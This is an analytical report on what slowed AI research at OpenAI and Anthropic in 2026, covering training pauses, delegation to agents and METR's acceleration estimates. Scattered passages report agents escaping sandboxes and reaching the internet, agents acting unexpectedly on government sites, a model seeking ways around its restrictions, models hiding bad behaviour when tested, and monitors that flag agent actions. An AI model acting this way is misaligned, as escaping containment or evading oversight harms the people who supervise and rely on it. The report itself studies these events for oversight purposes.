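OpenAI also permanently abandoned two models. It deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company wouldn't resume training the model involved in September's incident. The length of a pause doesn't measure this kind of loss. If a company abandons a model after two months of training, it may have to repeat much of that work, though it keeps the code and what its researchers have learned.

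OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses, got out of sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down.

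OpenAI's training now runs without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This may slow some experiments long after the pause, because researchers have to collect in advance whatever a model would otherwise look up online. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

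Anthropic has announced changes but hasn't yet described them. On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on how fast the company's AI is progressing, where it stands against its policy, and what new safety and security steps it is taking.

### How much research the pauses cost

Two weeks is 14/365, or about 3.8% of a year. Together with September's 11 days, the most affected training lost 25 days, or 6.8% of a year. The cost to the company as a whole is smaller if other work continued. A simple estimate is:

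share of a year's research lost = (days / 365) × *a* × (1 − *r*)

Here *a* is the share of research that the pause affects, and *r* is the share of the affected work that researchers replace with something equally useful. If a two-week pause affects half of a company's research and researchers replace none of it, the company loses 1.9% of a year's research, or about a week. If the pause affects a quarter of the research and researchers replace 85% of that, the loss is 0.14%, or about half a day.

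OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that in the week after the company restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease, although OpenAI measured computing power and not useful research.

These percentages suggest a net loss of roughly 2% of the computing power in the work that OpenAI analysed. If Astra-class models started with 1 unit of computing power and other models with *B* units, Astra-class models lost 0.592 units and the others gained 0.172 × *B*. That gain equals 85% of the loss, so *B* is about 2.9, and Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total beforehand. The net loss was the remaining 15% of 0.592, or about 0.09 units out of 3.9.

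The chips were almost as busy as before, but the research may have been less valuable. Researchers had presumably chosen Astra because it was the best fit for those experiments. Some of the replacement work would have happened later anyway, and some may have been experiments nobody had thought worth running first. High chip use didn't guarantee useful research under Ai2's old scheduler either.

July also differed from August. OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training on 20 July and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted their work. Other models couldn't easily take over because the restrictions also applied beyond Astra. OpenAI gives no percentage for this drop, so the 85% figure may be far too optimistic for the two-week pause.

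The formula can also underestimate the delay to a new model. If the model depends on the paused training, a two-week pause delays it by the full two weeks, even if the pause affects only a tenth of the company's research. That is nearly 8% of a six-month development cycle. OpenAI's largest run may have lost much more time. If the hold began on 20 July and the September pause also applied to this run, the run was stopped for 50 of the 73 days up to 1 October.

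A pause of the same length also loses more progress when research moves faster. According to ETV Bharat, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier. At that pace, a two-week pause would lose about as much progress as a four-week pause would have the year before.

### Whether the policies bind under competition

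The stoppages can be evidence that companies keep their safety promises even when it hurts them. OpenAI held back its most advanced models while preparing to sell shares to the public, though its closest rival, Anthropic, wasn't publicly doing the same. A company that cared only about winning would have looked for a less damaging response. On 14 August, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios noted that the two companies might release models on different schedules as a result.

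Public pressure explains some of this. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced its September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. But if the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, it began on 20 September, five days before the announcement. OpenAI may have extended the pause to more work before announcing it, but it evidently stopped some work before the public knew there was a problem.

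Sceptics can point out that the pauses were short and mostly followed incidents. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework didn't trigger the July or September pauses. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach broader than its current framework, which it would revise. The people who ordered the pauses also decided when to end them. In September, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, a standard the company applies to itself.

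Sceptics can also cite Anthropic's February rewrite of its safety policy, which dropped an unconditional pledge before the company had to choose between a long pause and losing ground to a competitor. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals may be right, but every frontier company could make it, and if they all did, none would stop first.

The August pause on Astra is the best evidence that companies can stop work before something goes wrong. OpenAI acted on its own test results, as its framework required, and Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in had happened only weeks earlier and may have made the company more cautious, but the rule already existed. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also followed internal tests, although it held back a product and may not have slowed research.

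Anthropic's stoppages went beyond what its policy strictly required. Its firm commitments to delay apply only once a model crosses the automated R&D threshold, and Pistillo and colleagues write that by November the company had said only that it might soon meet part of that definition. Yet it paused riskier training in the summer. At both companies, executives' judgement seems to have mattered at least as much as the written rules. That makes the stoppages harder to predict, because a new chief executive or a stronger competitor could change the outcome even if the policy stayed the same.

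A voluntary pause delays research as much as a compulsory one while it lasts, so a forecast of AI progress depends on how often companies will pause and how long they will tolerate it. So far, OpenAI has accepted interruptions of a few weeks. No frontier company has publicly stopped its main research for several months while a competitor caught up, so the events of 2026 can't show whether any would.

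According to Condon, OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. It stopped reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, or about a third of the time. Pauses at that rate would slow this work considerably. If those 25 days were the only ones in a year, the loss would be about 7% of the year. The safeguards OpenAI has already built should shorten some future pauses, but more capable models may also find weaknesses that nobody has prepared for.

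## When do researchers let agents run experiments that matter?

Even when company policy allows an agent to use the newest model and chips are available, someone has to decide whether to let it run an experiment alone, usually the researcher whose experiment it is. If she refuses, or checks every step, the work moves at her pace. Whether she is right to hold back depends on how often the agent fails and how serious a failure would be.

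### What a mistake costs

Suppose that letting an agent set up and supervise a training run saves $2,000 of a researcher's time but raises the chance of a spoiled run, one that produces nothing usable, by 5 percentage points. For a $10,000 run, the extra risk costs $500 on average, so she should delegate. For a $1 million run, it costs $50,000, so she shouldn't. The two sides balance at:

break-even cost = time saved / added risk = $2,000 / 0.05 = $40,000

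The same researcher can therefore be right to trust an agent with fifty small runs but not with one large run. A better model adds less risk, which raises the limit to $200,000 if the added risk is 1 percentage point and to $2 million if it is 0.1 points. Even $2 million is far below the cost of the largest training runs.

It is also hard to know that the added risk is so small. To be 95% sure that an agent spoils fewer than one run in 1,000, a team would have to watch it finish about 3,000 runs without spoiling any. A company can build that record on small experiments but not on its largest runs, which are rare. An agent that handles small runs well may still fail at a large one.

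Good monitoring can prevent the total loss that the example assumes. A $2 million run that lasts 20 days costs $100,000 a day. If someone checks it once a day and can restart it from a saved copy, a mistake wastes at most a day's spending, and the extra risk costs up to $5,000. With a check every eight hours, that falls to about $1,700, and delegation is worthwhile again as long as the checks cost little. Somebody also has to act on what the checks find. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

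A bigger omission is the chance of a wrong result that nobody notices. Suppose the agent adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a plausible but false finding, and the team would spend $500,000 building on it. That adds $5,000 to the expected cost, more than delegation saves, even if the run itself costs only $100. So a cheap test that decides which data go into the next big model deserves more caution than an expensive one whose result nobody will use.

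The example also leaves out some reasons to delegate. Researchers spoil runs too, and an agent that watches a job all night may lower the risk. If it does, delegating makes sense however much the run costs. And if no researcher is free for three days, the team has to weigh the agent's possible mistakes against the delay.

### What staff hand over

Anthropic's staff still stepped in several times per Claude Code session in late 2025. Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

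Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. An expert can presumably describe the task more precisely and spot a bad answer sooner, so how much a company can safely delegate depends on its staff as well as its model.

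By September 2026, Anthropic was measuring delegation on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from automation level 0 (AL0), where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At AL4, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

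Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves more than 64% at AL3, so agents still did most of the work under close direction.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built this index from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much depends on that work. If the 26% consisted entirely of cheap tasks, researchers could still be refusing to let Claude lead any expensive run. The average can also understate the role of agents in some areas. Pistillo and colleagues point out that agents could already lead every task in one line of research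 while people stay involved in most of the others.

OpenAI reported in September that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, OpenAI estimates, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others that appear in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the same report:

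| Kind of task | Agents succeeded on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Agents are more than twice as likely to succeed at watching a run as at starting one. That suits a cautious researcher, who can launch an expensive run herself and leave an agent to watch it. But the table doesn't show what researchers allow agents to do, since an agent may fail at a launch that its user was willing to delegate.

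OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite a success rate of 35%. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. This makes sense if failures are easy to spot and waste little of their time. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, the agent succeeds 35% of the time, and she needs half an hour to write the instructions and check the result. Delegating then saves her 0.35 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.6 hours on average. If the instructions and checking take two and a half hours instead, she loses 0.4 hours on average and should do the task herself. Checking can take that long. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

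Troubleshooting is easy to check, because researchers can see whether a crashed job runs after the fix. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

People still make the highest-stakes decisions. OpenAI writes that people continue to judge which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering requiring people to approve certain decisions as agents take on more research, but hasn't said which ones.

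### Whether agents deserve more trust

In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic had another copy of Claude judge the sessions, and a session passed only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Users correct only the mistakes they notice, and the judge may miss the others too. The true failure rate may therefore be higher than 24%, and the unnoticed mistakes are the ones that matter most to a researcher worried about false findings.

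Anthropic ran a test closer to how people pick experiments, checking whether models choose better next steps than its researchers. In the 129 cases where the researcher had gone wrong, the best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In the 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, models made the better choice only about 20% of the time.

The two results together give a rough idea of when a company should let the model decide. If a share *w* of all decisions are like the 129 and the rest are like the 127, the model wins this often:

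0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

The result exceeds one half only if *w* is above 68%, so researchers would have to choose badly about two times in three before it made sense to let the model choose every time. Asking the model for a second opinion would make more sense, since it does best where the researcher does worst. This calculation again relies on a Claude judge and treats every decision as one of two extremes.

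Agents do much better when someone else has set the question and the scoring. In one Anthropic project, agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and reached 97%, after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so a team that had put it straight into a large training run would have trusted the agents too much, even though their result was correct in the original setting.

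OpenAI's researchers told the company that its agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people need to review closely before anyone scales it up, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

Such opinions help explain why people hold back, but they are less useful for measuring what agents can do. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey when it argued in February 2026 that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. Few people had taken part, the questions allowed only coarse answers, and their framing may have influenced the results. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion,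 but because of other evidence.

Together, these results support delegating well-specified work to agents and checking it before anyone bases a large run on it. They give little support for having a researcher approve every command.

### Why Claude waits for people 80% of the time

Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's workforce that Nathan Wilmers and three colleagues published in October 2026. Pistillo and colleagues cite this figure, but it does not show that researchers distrust agents. The study covers the whole company, including lawyers and salespeople, so the figure is not specific to researchers. It also leaves out agents that work unattended, since TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that it refers to interactive sessions, in which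 a person and Claude take turns.

The 80% includes cases where Claude is waiting for permission, which has to do with trust. It also includes cases where Claude has finished its task while the user is in a meeting, or needs a decision that only she can make.

The figure also depends on how many sessions people keep open, and a high figure can simply mean that they open more than they can attend to. Suppose an agent works for six minutes and then needs three minutes of a researcher's attention. If she has three sessions open, she gets back to each one just as it needs her, and each agent waits for three minutes out of every nine. If she has ten open, a full round takes her 30 minutes, so each agent works for six minutes and waits for 24, or 80% of the time. She gets the same amount done either way, because she deals with one request every three minutes.

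The figure does show that attention is scarce, and other results from the same study support this. By August, the agents employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. Inc. Russia reports the study's estimate that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything her agents produce.

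Trust determines how much attention a researcher gives each request. If the researcher with ten sessions trusted her agents enough to spend 90 seconds on each request instead of three minutes, she would get twice as much done with the same model.

### Reasons for caution that better models may not remove

Better models should reduce distrust that comes from an agent's mistakes, but trust also depends on habit, which develops as a researcher works with the tool. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic study of Claude Code users, reports that about 20% of the time, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude do everything without asking. People with at least 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, so they seem to have switched from approving each action in advance to watching for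 trouble.

Some of this difference probably comes from disappointed users giving up before their 750th session. If the rest is habit, it delays adoption by only months, since a researcher who starts ten sessions a day reaches 750 in 15 working weeks. But companies now replace their models every few months, so even that delay could mean that people are always using a new model with the caution they learned from an old one.

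Professional pride seems to matter less, though nobody has measured it well. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". Another missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other. Both were already delegating despite these regrets. At OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

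Researchers still trust their own ideas more than an agent's. One OpenAI researcher told the company that he was better than agents at knowing which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last. The results from Anthropic's 127 moments suggest that he had good reason to think he was better.

Accountability could be a more lasting obstacle. Suppose the researcher in the first example would spoil 5% of her runs herself, while the agent would spoil 10%. Colleagues forgive her own mistakes, but if the agent fails, they ask why she left it alone, so its failures feel twice as bad to her. She therefore doubles the agent's 10% to 20% when she compares its expected losses with her own, and the most expensive run she would delegate falls from $40,000 to about $13,000.

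Suppose a new model spoils only 5% of runs, the same as she does. The company would gain by letting it supervise every run, because that saves her time and adds no risk. But she still counts the agent's failures double, so she compares 10% with her own 5% and delegates only runs that cost less than $40,000. She won't delegate every run until the agent fails half as often as she does. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens wherever the person deciding takes more blame for an agent's mistakes than for her own.

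Holding someone responsible doesn't guarantee that they will look closely, either. Inc. Russia quotes a professor at Drexel University who warns that when AI works reliably for months, people learn that checking rarely changes anything. They still have to answer for the eventual mistake. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Some would have chosen it anyway, but requiring a human signature may often delay a company's work without adding an independent judgement.

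More capable models can also give researchers new reasons to distrust them. The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew in 2026 could do the work, but it looked for a way around its restrictions. Pistillo and colleagues argue that models are getting better at recognising tests and at hiding bad behaviour. If so, a clean record under supervision is weaker evidence of how an agent will act unsupervised, and the 3,000 successful runs in the earlier calculation might not be enough.

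The stakes may also rise as agents become more reliable. Chan and colleagues note that if AI progress speeds up, a single decision, such as whether to develop the next model, could lead to a much larger jump in capabilities than it does today. Under the delegation formula, if a better model halves the added risk but the runs that matter become twice as expensive, agents are no closer to being allowed to run them.

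### How quickly trust has grown

Distrust has been shrinking with almost every new model, which supports the view that it is a minor obstacle. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research work to leading a quarter of it. At OpenAI, the average researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to iXBT. Nobody can follow 16 agents step by step, so these researchers must have accepted a good deal of unsupervised work.

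The companies have also found ways to rely on agents without people watching them. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks each agent's actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people see only the 50 or so that seem most urgent.

Trust may have risen less than this growth suggests. OpenAI warns that its success rates may have improved partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate. Long unattended stretches are also still rare. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that among Claude Code users in general, the longest 0.1% of work steps grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, but the median step lasted about 45 seconds. The longest steps then became somewhat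 shorter. Anthropic thinks this may be because many new users had joined and people had gone back from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

For everyday research work, though, the reply is convincing, because wariness that gives way within months can't slow research for long. It is much less convincing for expensive runs and decisions that are hard to reverse, because people at both companies still make those decisions and neither company has shown that this is changing. A good measure would be the cost of the largest run that each new model may start as an agent without asking anyone. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose a similar figure, the amount of computing power agents can use for experiments at their own discretion. If the cost limit rose tenfold with each model, distrust would soon stop slowing even large experiments. If it stayed at a few thousand dollars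 while agents took over most of the small experiments, researchers would have to approve a rapidly growing number of requests for larger runs.

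## How much do the frictions slow AI research in total?

Delays from review, security, computing power, safety policy and distrust add up when they follow one another, but some happen at the same time, so summing them all would overstate the total. For example, if a new program waits one day for a reviewer while its team waits three days for chips, a faster reviewer would not save any time.

The project takes 100 days without AI. Agents then make the coding ten times faster, the company removes review and approvals, and finally it halves the wait for compute and training runs.

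| Days spent on | Without AI | Coding 10 times faster | Also no review or approvals | Also half the compute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Review | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting for compute and runs | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Approvals | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Judgement | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| Speedup | 1 | about 1.6 | about 2.0 | about 2.9 |

Before AI, removing the 15 days of review and approvals would have made the project 1.18 times faster. Once agents write the code, those 15 days take up nearly a quarter of the project, and removing them makes it 1.31 times faster. Making the coding another ten times faster would save only 3.6 days, in line with Amdahl's law.

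How much of the remaining 64 days is friction depends on what causes the 30 days of waiting. If the chips spend all that time running the experiment, only review and approvals are friction, and the project takes 1.3 times as long as necessary. If a badly managed queue causes half the wait, friction accounts for 30 of the 64 days, and the project takes 1.9 times as long as necessary.

Neither figure includes the benefits of review. Suppose that skipping review adds a 20% chance that a bug ruins a 30-day run, which the team then has to repeat. That adds six days on average, so removing review and approvals saves nine days instead of 15.

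Frontier companies don't publish breakdowns like this for their real projects. But one can compare how fast a company's models improve, with all its frictions in place, with how much more its staff get done. If researchers became many times more productive but the models improved no faster, something would have to be offsetting the gain.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR tried to measure this at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes much of the assessment, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, staff numbers, internal surveys and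 records of how much code people and agents produced. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's models made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

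METR's less precise overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is informal, whereas the confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the benchmark trend.

METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't achieved the current acceleration by expanding its training compute faster than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it considered this number very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter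 more.

METR also looked for limits on better algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and it wasn't confident in its final assessment.

This is weaker evidence against friction than it may seem. Of the frictions inside an AI company, only competition for compute clearly overlaps with METR's list. Slow reviews or a reluctance to delegate could each reduce a company's research by a fifth without preventing further progress. Anthropic's output during a summer of stricter rules is better evidence. The company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, yet it finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI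 to speed up its own development?*. The pause may have delayed those models, but it can't have stopped the company's main work for long.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement where the numbers would be most useful.

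### How firm the doubling is

The figure of 1.9 depends on which models METR counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the lower number, METR suggested that Anthropic's scores for its earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

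The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that customers can't use yet. thezvi's post notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on a few models that people outside Anthropic can't test for themselves.

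Another doubt is that a benchmark has to use tasks that a program or another model can grade, and much research can't be graded that way. METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, includes a study of AI solutions to real programming problems. The solutions had all passed the automatic tests, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of them.

The doubling could still be right despite a gap like this, because METR compared growth rates. If half of the passing solutions were usable in 2024 and half are usable now, usable solutions have grown as fast as passing ones. The estimate is too high only if the gap has widened, which could happen if companies increasingly train models on tasks that are easy to grade. METR listed this focus among the reasons it might be overstating the acceleration. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually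 slow, which would make any later period look fast.

METR doesn't seem to have set out to find a large speedup. According to thezvi, its team hadn't expected one, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Team members still disagreed after seeing the evidence. METR's estimate could be too low, because further automation may already be speeding up work that hasn't yet produced a finished model.

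All of this concerns Anthropic, which uses its own coding agent heavily and doesn't have to share its chips with a search engine or social network. The same models might speed up research less at Google, where researchers complain about needing approval from many layers of management, or more at a company with more spare chips. Applying METR's number to either company would require a similar investigation there.

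### Why research sped up more than progress did

Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better methods. If training compute grew no faster than before, better methods must explain all of the acceleration, so research must have sped up more than overall progress did.

In an example from Anthropic's safety policy, compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple every year, a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which would normally take three years of research.

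In general, if overall progress becomes *P* times as fast and a share *c* of normal progress comes from compute, the research has to become *R* times as fast:

R = (P − c) / (1 − c)

In Anthropic's example, *c* is one half, so *R* = 2*P* − 1. If *P* is 1.9, METR's benchmark figure, then research became 2.8 times as fast. If *P* is between 1.3 and 3, METR's informal range, then research became 1.6 to 5 times as fast.

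The equal split is only an example, and improvements in research and compute don't combine this neatly in practice. A company may, for instance, discover a method that works only with a large amount of compute. Still, comparing a researcher's productivity with a doubling of AI progress will exaggerate how much of the gain was lost.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, METR's 80% figure implies that AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without that contribution, the new rate would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. The true contribution is probably somewhat larger, because researchers were already using AI before October 2025 and the old rate includes that help.

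Some of the 80% may be due to faster growth in research compute rather than AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need chips to run experiments. If a company expanded that supply faster than before, its researchers would make more progress even with the same AI.

The elasticity formula for labour and compute shows how much this could matter. If the elasticity is 1 and both inputs have equal weight, the speed of research is the square root of the product of labour and compute. Suppose research has become twice as fast. If AI quadrupled labour while experimental compute stayed on its previous trend, AI would account for the whole speed-up, since √(4 × 1) = 2. But research would also be twice as fast if labour and experimental compute had each doubled, since √(2 × 2) = 2, and AI would then account for only half of the speed-up.

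METR was much better placed than outsiders to tell these cases apart, because it saw Anthropic's figures on compute in many areas. Even with those figures, part of the answer depends on how one counts the chips that run agents. They could count as AI labour or as research compute, and a company that bought more chips to run more agents has increased both.

The amount of friction the evidence suggests depends on how much of the speedup came from extra chips. If AI quadrupled research labour and research doubled in speed with no extra chips, a shortage of experiments could explain the whole difference. If extra chips contributed half of the doubling, AI and the chips each made research about 1.4 times as fast, so more of the benefit from the same gain in staff productivity must have been lost.

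### Why twelve times the productivity gives twice the progress

Different ways of measuring what AI does for Anthropic give very different answers:

| Measure | Size | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code | 8 times | Code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 |
| Staff poll, March 2026 | about 4 times | What people said they produced, with and without AI |
| Informal polls, October 2026 | about 12 times | What users of the best internal model said about their productivity |
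| METR's benchmark analysis | 1.9 times | Growth in model scores since October 2025 against growth before |

The figures of 12 and 2 cover different people and different periods, and friction is only one of the reasons they differ. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that friction removes five sixths of the benefit.

Timing alone explains a good part of the gap between the polls and the benchmark trend. The polls in which staff reported being 12 times as productive covered people using Anthropic's most capable internal model in October. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported only half as much, according to The Indian Express. Productivity gains in October can't have contributed much to a model that finished training in July. The benchmark trend reflects help from the weaker models that researchers had for most of the year.

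People also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR called the October polls very weak evidence because the staff had put little effort into their answers. In an earlier METR study, from 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes even the March figure, arguing that a true fourfold gain would mean we should expect AI to transform the world far sooner. The post asks Anthropic to define the gain precisely, publish its senior researchers' estimates, and ideally have someone outside the company run the surveys.

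Survey wording can produce a large gap in results even if everyone answers honestly. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the value question.

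The two differ because people change what they do when a task takes less time. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 36 of them on her usual work, which AI makes twice as fast, so she does 72 hours' worth of her old work. In the other four, agents build charts and small tools that would have taken her 200 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 272 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say she is 6.8 times as fast. But if the charts and tools are worth only as much as eight hours of her old work, the week's work is worth twice as much as before.

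METR suspects that Anthropic's staff estimate how much faster AI makes them rather than how much more value they produce, and thinks this makes their estimates too high. It recommends that AI companies ask about value, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew how badly people had estimated such gains before.

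The survey has weaknesses of its own. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR also had little way to check the answers. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. But the survey was much larger than most of Anthropic's. Fewer than 20 people answered each of the surveys Anthropic published with its Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 models.

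Diminishing returns reduce the benefit further. If a team can test ten ideas a month instead of two, it will start with the two it would have tested anyway, and the other eight will probably be worse. Researchers also write the programs they need most before the ones that would only be convenient.

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that eight times as much code still implies a substantial gain. According to METR's summary, he concluded that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. A simple model shows how this can follow. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's work is 1, and coding has a weight of *w*, eight times the code multiplies her output by 8 to the power of *w*. That doubles her output if *w* is one third and multiplies it by 2.8 if *w* is one half.

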